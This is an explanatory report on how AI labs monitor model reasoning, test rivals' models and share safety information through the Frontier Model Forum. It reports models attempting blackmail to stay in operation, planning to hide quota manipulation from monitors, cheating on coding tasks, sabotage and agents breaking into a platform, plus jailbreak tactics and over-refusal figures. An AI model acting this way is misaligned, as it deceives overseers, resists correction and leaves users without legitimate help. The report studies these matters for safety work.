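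OpenAI also trained a family of models, with up to a 100-fold difference in the computing power used for their initial training. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. However, it used more computing power per answer and was slightly less capable. OpenAI trained each model in this experiment only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

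These measurements are useful but are not the shared standard that Korbak and colleagues wanted. OpenAI could include only outside models that revealed their full reasoning, which meant an older Claude model and two Chinese ones. Rival labs can't easily check the monitorability of each other's models while they keep the chains of thought private.

### What system cards disclose

By the time Korbak gave a talk called *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, all three leading labs had begun to discuss the subject in their system cards, which he welcomed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) had also recommended publishing evaluations as an industry norm.

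Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, checked how much the labs reveal. They scored 21 possible indicators for how informative each was and how practical it was to report. They then chose one indicator for each of the five conditions that monitoring depends on, and compared these with what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. Bearman's think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also published Delaney and colleagues' report.

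| Indicator | Question it answers | What the three labs disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access to raw reasoning and architecture details | Does the model still need to reason in text? | Partial; some labs have shared raw chains of thought with the evaluator METR |
| Naturalness | Can people read the text? | Partial; Google DeepMind uses the proposed scale of 0 to 4, and the others use their own measures |
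| Faithfulness | Does the text match how the model reached its answer? | Partial; no lab reports a full set of tests |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour does the monitor miss? | Partial; the labs use different tests and set-ups |
| Uplift | How much does reading the text add to watching actions? | Full, though the tests differ |

No lab covers all five indicators. Davies and Bearman argue that full reporting is feasible because at least one lab has reported each indicator. That seems a little generous, since they found only partial disclosure at every lab for four of the five. Their partial marks can also reflect research papers rather than system cards. For instance, Google DeepMind doesn't systematically report faithfulness in its safety reports, but its staff have studied it elsewhere.

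Uplift comes closest to what Korbak and colleagues asked for. OpenAI was the first to report it in an ordinary model release, with GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, and the other two labs now publish figures of this kind too. But the tests vary so much that readers can't tell whose models are easiest to monitor, and most results come from private evaluations that outsiders can't repeat. The labs have largely followed the paper's advice to publish but have not agreed on the standard it called for.

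Davies and Bearman mostly left out measures of training pressure on the chain of thought. Outsiders often can't verify such measures, and labs are reluctant to reveal how they train. This makes it hard to check for two of the dangers in the 2025 paper: direct training on the reasoning and indirect pressure from training on the answers. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it was "fairly confident" that the model had faced no significant direct grading of its chain of thought, but readers have to take that on trust.

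### Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". On the evaluation suite from December 2025, monitors that read only the model's reasoning did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. This was mostly because Astra wrote less and often left out the evidence a monitor needed. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but those that saw everything generally did worse.

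Astra can also solve much longer problems than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute gave models competition maths problems and allowed no written reasoning. It estimated that Astra had a 50% chance of solving problems that take a human 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score. It also found that Astra had more control over the content of its chain of thought, though less so over long stretches of reasoning.

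These results fit the 2025 argument. Korbak and colleagues predicted that fewer tasks would require written reasoning as models improved, and OpenAI used two of their terms when it described Astra as having less "propensity and necessity" to put its reasoning into words. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal the long reasoning that a truly hard task requires. Models still seem to need written reasoning for those tasks, which leaves that reasoning open to monitoring, but fewer tasks now require it.

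The causes are less clear. Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in earlier models. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, reported that part of the model uses recurrent depth, a design in which a block of layers processes its own output several times before the model writes anything. If a 100-layer model ran a 20-layer block five times, it could do about 180 steps in a row without writing any text. The 2025 paper had warned about such designs. Jakub Pachocki, one of its authors, and other OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible.

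OpenAI said it was "quite confident" that architecture didn't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. That statement doesn't directly address the jump in what Astra can do without a chain of thought. Davies and Bearman noted that OpenAI had not categorically confirmed the reported design. If the report is accurate, OpenAI hadn't publicly given the full explanation that the 2025 paper suggested for such a design choice.

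Other labs have reported smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, though still legible, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its chain of thought than an earlier Mythos model. All three labs chose to disclose results that made their own products look harder to oversee. These admissions about specific products are stronger evidence of a problem than the joint paper was.

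OpenAI released Astra anyway, saying it was more likely than its predecessor to respect security and safety restrictions. The 2025 paper allows for this trade-off. But OpenAI's evidence for better behaviour comes largely from tests. Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned, so Apollo didn't consider low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests substantial evidence either way. It is harder for a lab to know whether good behaviour in tests will continue outside them when it can learn less from the model's reasoning.

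According to TechRadar, Pachocki said at the launch that OpenAI would "withhold scaling" if its ability to monitor alignment fell below a certain level. OpenAI makes a similar promise in the system card but gives no number, and it would accept a further decline in that ability if it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

### Can training restore it?

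Monitorability may be easier to recover than the 2025 paper implied. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that rewards models for reasoning that helps predict the answer that follows. For each question, the model writes several chains of thought, each with an answer. The method then compares an answer's probability given its own chain of thought with its average probability across all the chains.

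Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2 after each of three others. The average across all four is 0.35, so the answer is about 2.3 times as likely after its own chain as on average, and that chain earns a reward. If the answer were equally likely after all four, its own chain would contain no specific information about it and would earn no reward. Anwar and colleagues also penalised changes in how the model gets from a given chain of thought to an answer, to discourage the model from developing a private code. They trained it without feedback from a monitor, so it had no particular monitor to learn to fool.

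The researchers first trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to reason more briefly, which lowered its monitorability score on a set of science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method then recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the loss. In another experiment, they started with a small model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks without mentioning it. A monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% afterwards, while its false alarm rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding only longer reasoning raised the catch rate to just 3.9%.

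In these experiments, Anwar and colleagues repaired damage they had deliberately caused, in models much less capable than Astra. The monitor still missed most of the cheating in the second experiment. The results also don't show that the method would work on a model that can solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning. But they suggest that a lab that loses some monitorability through training could spend more on training to recover part of it.

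### What followed the paper and what it caused

The labs did much of what Korbak and colleagues recommended, but they were already working on the problem. OpenAI published a study of chain-of-thought monitoring in March 2025, and five of the joint paper's six OpenAI authors had worked on it. Four of the five Anthropic authors had helped write a May 2025 paper on whether reasoning models reveal what influenced their answers. Google DeepMind researchers, including Shah, released a study of when models can evade monitors eight days before the joint paper. Pachocki and Baker then co-wrote the research behind OpenAI's December evaluations, which they might well have done without the joint paper.

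Events since then have given the labs other reasons to act. In July 2026, a year after the paper, several OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught them, but it wasn't running. The company has since extended monitoring to all uses of Astra that involve tools, and the break-in is a more likely cause than the paper. Regulation may also have contributed. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the EU's code of practice turns the paper's reporting request into a filing with the EU's AI Office.

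Comparing the three labs with companies whose staff didn't sign the paper would help show whether it made a difference. If those companies disclosed much less, the paper might have influenced the three labs, though labs that already cared about monitoring were also more likely to have staff who signed. Davies and Bearman audited only labs with authors on the paper, so their results don't allow this comparison.

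The paper's clearest effect may be on what people expect of the labs. According to Kahn, when the reports about Astra's design came out, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler wrote that, if they were true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Korbak and colleagues had said only that developers might consider whether to proceed with such an architecture. By 2026, at least some people treated this warning as a rule, which is roughly what Kokotajlo had hoped common knowledge would achieve.

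People who signed the 2025 paper later disagreed about Astra. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, called the model's ability to solve hard maths problems without writing out its reasoning "extremely concerning", according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026). Pachocki said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Redwood Research has since proposed that labs publish externally verified information about how much reasoning their architectures allow without text. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard, which suggests the labs had not agreed on one.

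Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, another co-author, has proposed terms for such an agreement. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese...* ("neuralese" is reasoning in internal numbers that people can't read), he suggests that labs use a model internally only if a monitor reliably catches it when testers push it to attempt sophisticated sabotage. Labs could choose any monitoring method, so they wouldn't have to rely on the chain of thought. He would start with a joint statement or a call for legislation.

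One reply to Hubinger is that there should also be a rule about architecture. By the time a lab can test a finished model, it has spent heavily on training and has strong reasons to interpret ambiguous results in the model's favour. A new architecture might also do little harm at first but make each later generation harder to monitor, so the lab would get clear evidence only after it had come to depend on the architecture. Hubinger thinks it is easier to persuade a lab to drop a design once there is evidence that the design harms monitoring.

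## What do labs learn by testing each other's models?

A lab's researchers tend to test for safety problems they have already thought of, so a rival's tests may find others. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house tests on each other's models, and on 27 August they published the results in two separate reports.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested four models then used in ChatGPT (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and reported the results in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025). Each lab compared the other's models with its own. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer directly, while o3, o4-mini and the two Claude models are reasoning models, although testers can switch off Claude's reasoning. Both companies have since replaced all six models several times, so the scores are now useful mainly for understanding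 this kind of testing.

### Two different sets of tests

OpenAI mostly used tests it already ran on its own models. Some checked whether a model followed its operator's instructions when a user pushed against them. Others tried to jailbreak the model (trick it into giving help it should refuse) or asked factual questions to see how often it made up an answer. OpenAI also looked for scheming, which includes lying, cheating on a task and deliberately underperforming. It had designed 13 simulated tasks for this with Apollo Research, and ran each 100 times per model. In one task, the model can get a restricted tool only by promising not to use it, and then finds that using it would produce a much better result.

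Anthropic relied more on long, open-ended conversations. Agents built on Claude generated thousands of simulated interactions, and an investigator agent ran 50 investigations of about 100 turns each on every model. Researchers also built fictional scenarios by hand in which a model could blackmail someone, leak documents or deny a person medical care.

### The main results

Anthropic's main concern about OpenAI's models was misuse. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, bioweapons and terrorist attack planning. Often a direct request was almost enough. In other cases, according to Heise's *Jailbreak or drug lab?*, the user had to repeat the request and add a flimsy excuse, such as doing research to prevent harm.

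Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model in the exercise, on most of the dimensions it measured. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to validate a simulated user's delusions after some initial pushback. Every model except o3 had at least some trouble with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. All the models from both companies would attempt blackmail to stay in operation if the scenario gave them a clear opportunity and a strong incentive.

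In OpenAI's most striking result, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its hallucination tests. Web search would have made most of the questions easy, but the tests didn't allow it. On questions about real people, o3 refused just over a tenth as often as Claude and gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also hallucinated more. GPT-4o did best, ahead of OpenAI's reasoning models.

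On a second set of factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers. Suppose two models are each right half the time when they answer, but one refuses 70 of 100 questions and the other refuses none. The first gives 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and the second gives 50 of each. Which model is safer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and the test doesn't measure that. In *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025), OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba says the best balance is probably somewhere in between, with OpenAI's models refusing more often and Anthropic's less.

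The scheming tests showed almost no difference between the companies. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning enabled had some of the highest. OpenAI also noticed that o3 was usually explicit in its chain of thought when it planned to lie, whereas Opus 4 often avoided such language. In one run, Opus 4 was asked about getting around a limit on its computing quota, and it planned an explanation "without directly admitting to config manipulation". A monitor looking for plain statements of intent might have missed this. The joint paper on chain-of-thought monitoring had warned about this sort of weakness a month earlier.

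### Where the second set of tests helped

The results for o4-mini are the best argument for labs testing each other's models, because OpenAI's main jailbreak test alone would have made the model look much safer than it was. That test took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each one in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or asking how people did something "in the past". o4-mini resisted these attacks strongly, with a few failures. Anthropic's tests put it in long conversations with simulated users, often with operator instructions that gave it permission to help with almost anything. The simulated users got it to help with serious crimes, sometimes without using any trick.

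Each lab also found a kind of excessive caution in the other's model that its own model showed less. OpenAI found that Claude declined too many factual questions, while Anthropic found that o3 was the model most likely to refuse harmless requests. It refused about 4% of a set of extreme cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. These findings are compatible, because a model can be cautious about facts and relaxed about unusual requests.

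In another test, OpenAI told models to act as maths tutors and guide students without giving away the answer. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off and o3 both did well. Sonnet resisted appeals to authority or sympathy, such as a message from a "program director", but tended to believe users who claimed that the rules had changed. o3 tended to resist those claims but give in to authority or sympathy. The hardest prompt, a calm request from someone claiming to be a fellow tutor evaluating the lesson, fooled all but one of the models tested. Each company could learn from this comparison which kind of pressure its own model handled badly.

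OpenAI presented most of what it learned as confirmation. It said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its own existing research priorities. It also said the more unusual tests, such as those on whistleblowing, helped check whether its models behaved well outside the areas it usually measures. That is a modest benefit, although a company has an incentive to say it already knew about its problems.

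### Which results deserve the most trust

OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions because each lab knew its own models better and had better access to them. Each lab also chose which tests to run, so it could have favoured areas where its own models were strong. Some of the findings are still credible because the design made them less likely to appear.

Most of Anthropic's tests used a text-based set-up that departed from OpenAI's recommended way of running its models, which may have put o3 at a disadvantage. Claude models also did much of the scoring, and they might have given higher scores to answers that resembled their own. Despite these possible biases, o3 did better than Opus 4, which makes the finding more convincing than the same result from a neutral test. The finding also goes against Anthropic's commercial interest.

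Some of Claude's good results may partly reflect how the tests were made. In OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions, Claude narrowly beat o3. But human testers had found the prompts by attacking OpenAI's models, and OpenAI reused them unchanged on Claude. Attacks designed for one model often work less well on another, so Claude may have been no more secure than o3. OpenAI had also developed the scheming tasks mostly against its own smaller models, and a fairer set might have favoured o3 over Claude.

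Automatic grading also made the results less reliable. A few grading mistakes can change the main jailbreak score a lot because it counts only the most harmful tenth of attempts against a model. If a model answers everything safely but the grader marks 5% of its answers as completely harmful, those answers make up half of the worst tenth, and the score drops from 1 to 0.5. OpenAI checked many of the failures by hand and concluded that grader errors explained most of Claude's apparent disadvantage against o3 and o4-mini.

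One of the misgraded examples involved a landlord who wanted to hide discrimination against families and disabled people. Sonnet 4 refused outright and was graded as passing. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants and told the landlord to follow fair housing law, but was graded as failing. OpenAI printed both answers, so readers can judge whether it was correcting a grading mistake or just being polite.

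It is reasonable to worry that the labs were too polite to each other, since both said they wanted more such work and a harsh report could have ended it. But each lab also had an interest in its own model looking safer, and good reason to be accurate, because the other could easily check claims about its own model and reply in public. OpenAI was not especially gentle about Claude's refusals, which it said limited the models' usefulness and needed "specific attention".

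Both labs added context that helped their own products. In SHADE-Arena, a test of hidden sabotage, Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributed this mainly to Claude's greater general skill and calculated that, after adjusting for skill, o4-mini was relatively effective. The adjustment makes sense for judging whether a model has a special talent for avoiding oversight. But a more skilled saboteur does more damage even if its skill is general, so the unadjusted result, which is less flattering to Anthropic, matters too.

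OpenAI publicised the weaknesses Anthropic had found in its models after launching GPT-5 in early August, and it repeatedly mentioned that GPT-5 improved on them. Admitting the weaknesses therefore did OpenAI less harm than it would have in June, which makes the admissions a weaker signal of candour.

### Why there were two reports

Because the labs published two reports, they didn't have to agree on whether a 70% refusal rate is a sign of honesty or a defect, and readers could see the contrasting results for o4-mini. OpenAI advised people to read both reports.

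The reports were not fully independent, though. OpenAI's report discusses what the company learned from Anthropic's findings, so OpenAI must have seen them before publication. If either lab persuaded the other to soften a finding, readers could not tell. Because the reports came out on the same day, neither company had to face bad headlines alone. Anthropic partly made up for these limits by releasing evaluation materials so that outside researchers could try similar tests.

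Soon after the tests, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing the team of breaking terms that forbid customers from using Claude to improve competing products. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that both companies said the cutoff had nothing to do with the safety exercise. Nicholas Carlini, by then at Anthropic, told Zeff that he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access and hoped such collaborations would happen more regularly.

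There is no evidence that the dispute changed either report. But the dispute does show that a lab needs a rival's permission to test its models, and that a commercial quarrel can put that permission at risk even when the safety teams get on well.

### The agreement that fell through in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have repeated the exercise. The index of Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists the 2025 report but no second exchange up to July 2026. No other frontier lab, including Google DeepMind and Meta, appears to have joined a similar exercise.

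OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a legally binding agreement to search each other's models for vulnerabilities and dangers, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* (September 2026). The companies and their lawyers had discussed it earlier that year. Under the draft, each company could have used the API that ordinary software developers use to test the other's commercially released models, but not its unreleased ones. Both promised not to keep the other's data, according to Wallstreetcn's *Report: OpenAI and Anthropic Are in Talks to Stress-Test Each Other*, a Chinese summary of the article.

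OpenAI and Anthropic dropped a deal to test each other's AI "for unknown reasons" after it reached the contract stage, according to coverage quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan, a financial writer, suggests some possible obstacles, but these are his own analysis, not the companies' explanation. One is that a tester learns where a competitor's model breaks, which is normally a trade secret. Another is distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one.

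Neither explanation fits the draft very well. The draft covered only models that anyone could already pay to use, so a company that wanted to distill a rival's model would hardly need a safety agreement to do it. Lawyers might still have worried about how to prove that a tester had deleted the data.

Ehsan's point about liability is stronger. If a rival warns a lab in writing that a model is dangerous and the lab keeps selling it, anyone who is later harmed can use the warning in court. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both labs, proposed similar cross-testing at a conference and said "the liability in that case would be enormous". *OpenAI and Anthropic share models for joint AI safety testing* noted that when the two reports came out in 2025, OpenAI was already facing a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT had given harmful advice connected with a teenager's suicide.

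Ehsan argues that this makes voluntary testing unstable, because only labs that take part build up a record of warnings. Partners in a reciprocal deal would both build up such a record, so neither would lose out to the other, but both could be at a disadvantage to labs outside the deal. He concludes that only a rule covering every lab would remove the problem. The same liability would also give labs more reason to act on warnings they could otherwise ignore without consequence.

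In mid-September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on steps to address safety problems (*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, Claims Journal, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said this had been going on for several weeks (same title, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were also expanding their work with outside evaluators, although Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found many doubts about those evaluators' independence and the state of their science.

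### Testing rivals without an agreement

Labs can also test a competitor's released models without a deal, and Anthropic has done so repeatedly. In October 2025, it published a study testing its own models and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI on more than 300,000 questions involving conflicts between values. It also released Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models, and in January 2026 it published new comparisons made with an updated version.

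In July 2026, a group that included researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute published *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a set of case studies of models from several companies. The paper describes models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, falsifying labels used to monitor AI and coaching whistleblowers in simulated high-stakes settings.

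By then the older tests had become much less informative about the leading models. *From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 study, put 22 models in scenarios where they could commit blackmail, espionage or murder. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and three recent Claude models misbehaved in at most 1% of cases under every instruction tested, even when told that no human would review their actions. A year earlier, every model in the OpenAI and Anthropic exercise had been willing to attempt blackmail. The newer models may be better behaved, or their developers may have trained them on situations like these, which are well known. Lynch and colleagues found failures in new scenarios, which is a reason not to rely on the low scores.

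It is hard to say how much the 2025 exercise contributed to the improvement. The nonprofit FAR.AI asked later models to talk people into harmful things, such as committing violence. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, according to *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. The two companies that had tested each other's models did better than the one that hadn't. But both were working to prevent misuse before the exercise, and three companies are too few to separate its effect from everything else they did differently.

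A lab that tests a rival's models on its own can choose its timing and doesn't have to submit its own models to the rival. But it has to test the product as sold, where an external filter may block a dangerous request before the tester sees how the model itself would respond. In 2025 the labs relaxed some of these filters for each other. Neither kind of testing has covered the models that labs use internally before release, and the abandoned 2026 agreement would have excluded them too.

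## What does the Frontier Model Forum publish, and what does it keep private?

OpenAI and Anthropic can warn each other about a dangerous flaw without a testing deal, because both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have agreed to exchange such information in private. The Forum's publications mostly explain how companies should look for dangers and include very little about what those companies have found.

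### Members, money and control

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said in the Forum's founding announcement (Anthropic, 2023) that they wanted to enable independent, standardised evaluations and build a public library of solutions for the industry. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026), a brief from May 2026, lists the same six members, and the Forum had announced no others by September. xAI and the Chinese labs are not members.

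To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must be able to build frontier models or offer them on a large scale. The Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company can be somewhat behind the leaders and still qualify. A 2024 version of the *Membership* page also required members to acknowledge publicly that frontier AI poses risks to public safety and society, to have a review process that could delay or suspend a release, and to fund the Forum for at least three years.

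All the members acknowledge the risks, which is unsurprising because a company that denied them couldn't join. The willingness of six competing companies to acknowledge them publicly is more informative.

The Frontier Model Forum is small. Its *Annual Report* lists operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The money comes from members' fees, which averaged about $500,000 per member in 2025. Programmes accounted for 61% of that year's spending, or about $1.8 million if the Forum spent everything it received. That would not pay for many experiments on frontier models.

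The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a separate $12 million pool of money from the four founding companies and several philanthropic donors. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025. One grant supported a 322-question test on practical problems in virology, which safety teams and regulators can now use.

Chris Meserole runs the Forum, and a board with one representative from each member oversees its work. Most board members have policy jobs. Anthropic's representative is its head of global affairs, OpenAI's is its head of national security policy, Google DeepMind's is its head of frontier policy and public affairs, and Meta's is its director of AI policy and governance. People in these jobs are likely to notice how the wording of a brief could affect regulation, but it isn't clear whether the board approves each one.

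The Forum has the US tax status of a trade association. It says it does not lobby, but it does advise the government. It sent five formal comments to US agencies between September 2024 and March 2026, and Chris Meserole testified to a House subcommittee on AI and cybersecurity in June 2026 (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). US law generally doesn't count invited comments and testimony as lobbying.

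### How a brief gets written

The Frontier Model Forum's staff gather material for its briefs from people inside the member companies. The Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from July 2024, drew on interviews and workshops with the members' safety experts. For its work on biology, the Forum has also met regularly with outside specialists.

The Frontier Model Forum's briefs on biosafety, incident reporting and biological tools don't name any authors, so a reader with doubts has no named author to ask, whereas Rohin Shah could answer questions about the 2025 chain-of-thought paper. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) offers "a field-wide perspective" and says it doesn't describe any single organisation's methods. The Forum is therefore responsible for a document that its members' experts helped to write, but no expert or company has to defend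 a particular claim in it.

Besides the 18 briefs, the Frontier Model Forum lists five technical reports, published between April 2025 and February 2026, on how to put a safety framework into practice. A safety framework is a document in which a company sets out which abilities would make a model too risky to use without extra precautions. The Forum also lists one research update, which gives a high-level summary of preliminary work on nuclear security.

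Some of the briefs make claims that could change how companies work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) warns that English-only tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) and advanced cyber risks may understate what a model can do, because some technical knowledge is mainly available in other languages. The Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that safeguards inside biological software are unlikely to be enough on their own, because AI agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. The evidence for this came from an experiment by RAND, an outside research organisation, not from the members' own laboratories.

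The Forum's briefs on biosafety, reporting, incidents and biological tools give no safety test results for named models, and the titles of its other publications don't suggest that those do either. The biological-tools brief does mention one success by a member's model, which suggested a new approach to treating cancer. A footnote identifies the model as Google's Gemma. For unfavourable results about named models, readers have to go to the companies' own system cards or to outside testers.

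### The biosafety threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) claims to describe an "emerging industry consensus" on when a model's knowledge of biology becomes dangerous. A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them.

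The Forum found some version of the common threshold in all six members' safety frameworks, but the wording differs, as the closest matches in May 2025 show.

| Company | Whom the model would help | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or technical background | Online resources as of 2023 |
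| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | Not given in the brief |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Microsoft | An actor with low skill | Not given in the brief |
| OpenAI | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |

A science graduate could count as a novice under OpenAI's definition. Microsoft would probably call the same person medium-skilled, and it assigns a lower risk level to helping medium-skilled people than to helping unskilled people.

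The choice of comparison can matter even more. Suppose a novice would complete a dangerous procedure 5% of the time with the tools of 2021, 15% with today's tools and 20% with a new model. The new model quadruples the novice's chances compared with 2021, but raises them by only a third compared with today. Two companies could therefore get the same result on the same test and disagree about whether the help was significant.

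If new models are always compared with current tools, each one might add only a little danger over the last while the total keeps growing. The Forum recognises this problem but notes that using a fixed year as the baseline may become too inflexible as the world changes, and it does not settle which comparison to use.

The Forum also leaves each company to decide what "significant" means, and admits that this may make the companies' assessments hard to compare. It advises companies to combine several kinds of evidence, such as whether a model can help someone acquire materials or fix a failed protocol, but doesn't know which combination would show that a model has crossed the threshold. A company doesn't have to withhold a model that crosses it. Because an attacker would still need a laboratory and dangerous materials, the Forum recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when to do more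 tests or add safeguards.

Readers can check the claim of consensus against the companies' thresholds, which the brief reproduces. But some of the similarity between the six frameworks may come from discussions among the Forum's members rather than independent judgement, because the Forum had already published briefs on the components of such frameworks in November 2024 and on thresholds in February 2025.

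The companies roughly agree on what kind of capability should cause concern, but they haven't agreed on how much of it should, or said whether any model has reached a concerning level. A shared definition can still be useful, since a company that has accepted one will find it harder to argue later that help for amateurs doesn't matter.

### What to publish about biological tests

Two months before the threshold brief, the Frontier Model Forum suggested how much companies should reveal about their biological evaluations. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts 18 kinds of information into three groups.

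The public should get the study's research question, general method, main findings and limitations. The public report should normally also name the models tested and give full results for any public benchmark. Trusted networks get more, including detailed threat models (descriptions of who might cause harm and how) and in-depth methods. Specific weaknesses in a model, private datasets and details of training data stay with the developer and the few others who need them, such as national security agencies.

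The Forum has good reasons to keep some of this private. Instructions for making a particular model explain how to grow a virus would help an attacker as much as a researcher. The Forum suggests companies could share details of such a weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

Eight of the 18 categories, including model names and main findings, can move between groups depending on the results. If a test shows that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, a company may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Readers could therefore get a less detailed report when a test goes badly than when it goes well.

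Some experts argued for more openness whenever a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need details to check such a claim, and publishing them should be less hazardous if the claim is true. The Forum reports this view without adopting it as a rule.

It also recorded a disagreement about model enhancements, techniques such as extra training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. A reader who doesn't know which enhancements were used can't tell whether a low score means the model is incapable or the testers didn't try very hard. Many experts wanted companies to publish this information, but the Forum found too little agreement and proposed sharing it within trusted networks instead. It suggested that companies could still publish general facts, such as the number of hours spent on enhancement.

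The trusted networks can include other AI developers, so a competitor might see more of a company's evidence than most academics do. The Forum gives "proprietary concerns" as one of its reasons for keeping training data private, so the secrecy is not only for safety.

### What the members tell each other

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three categories of information: weaknesses in models, such as new jailbreaks or ways to corrupt training data; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, or acting without human control.

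The agreement also limits how recipients can use the information. The Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, all for safety and security, including improving safeguards, designing evaluations and preparing for incidents. The Forum says its arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said they had also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could be used for either research or an attack. The update doesn't say how many items the members shared, which companies contributed or what anyone fixed as a result. The May brief says the exchange led to "concrete safety and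 security improvements", but gives no example.

If Anthropic discovers a jailbreak that might also work on Google's models, private sharing lets it tell Google before attackers learn about it. Companies are also likely to be more candid when customers and journalists can't see what they share. The Forum now plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, which would help when a jailbreak works on their models too.

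But outsiders can't verify the benefits. They can't tell whether one member receives warnings and never sends any, or whether a company learned of a flaw and didn't fix it. The Forum could publish the number of warnings in each category, how many members sent one and how long fixes usually took. An attacker couldn't learn from these figures how to exploit a model.

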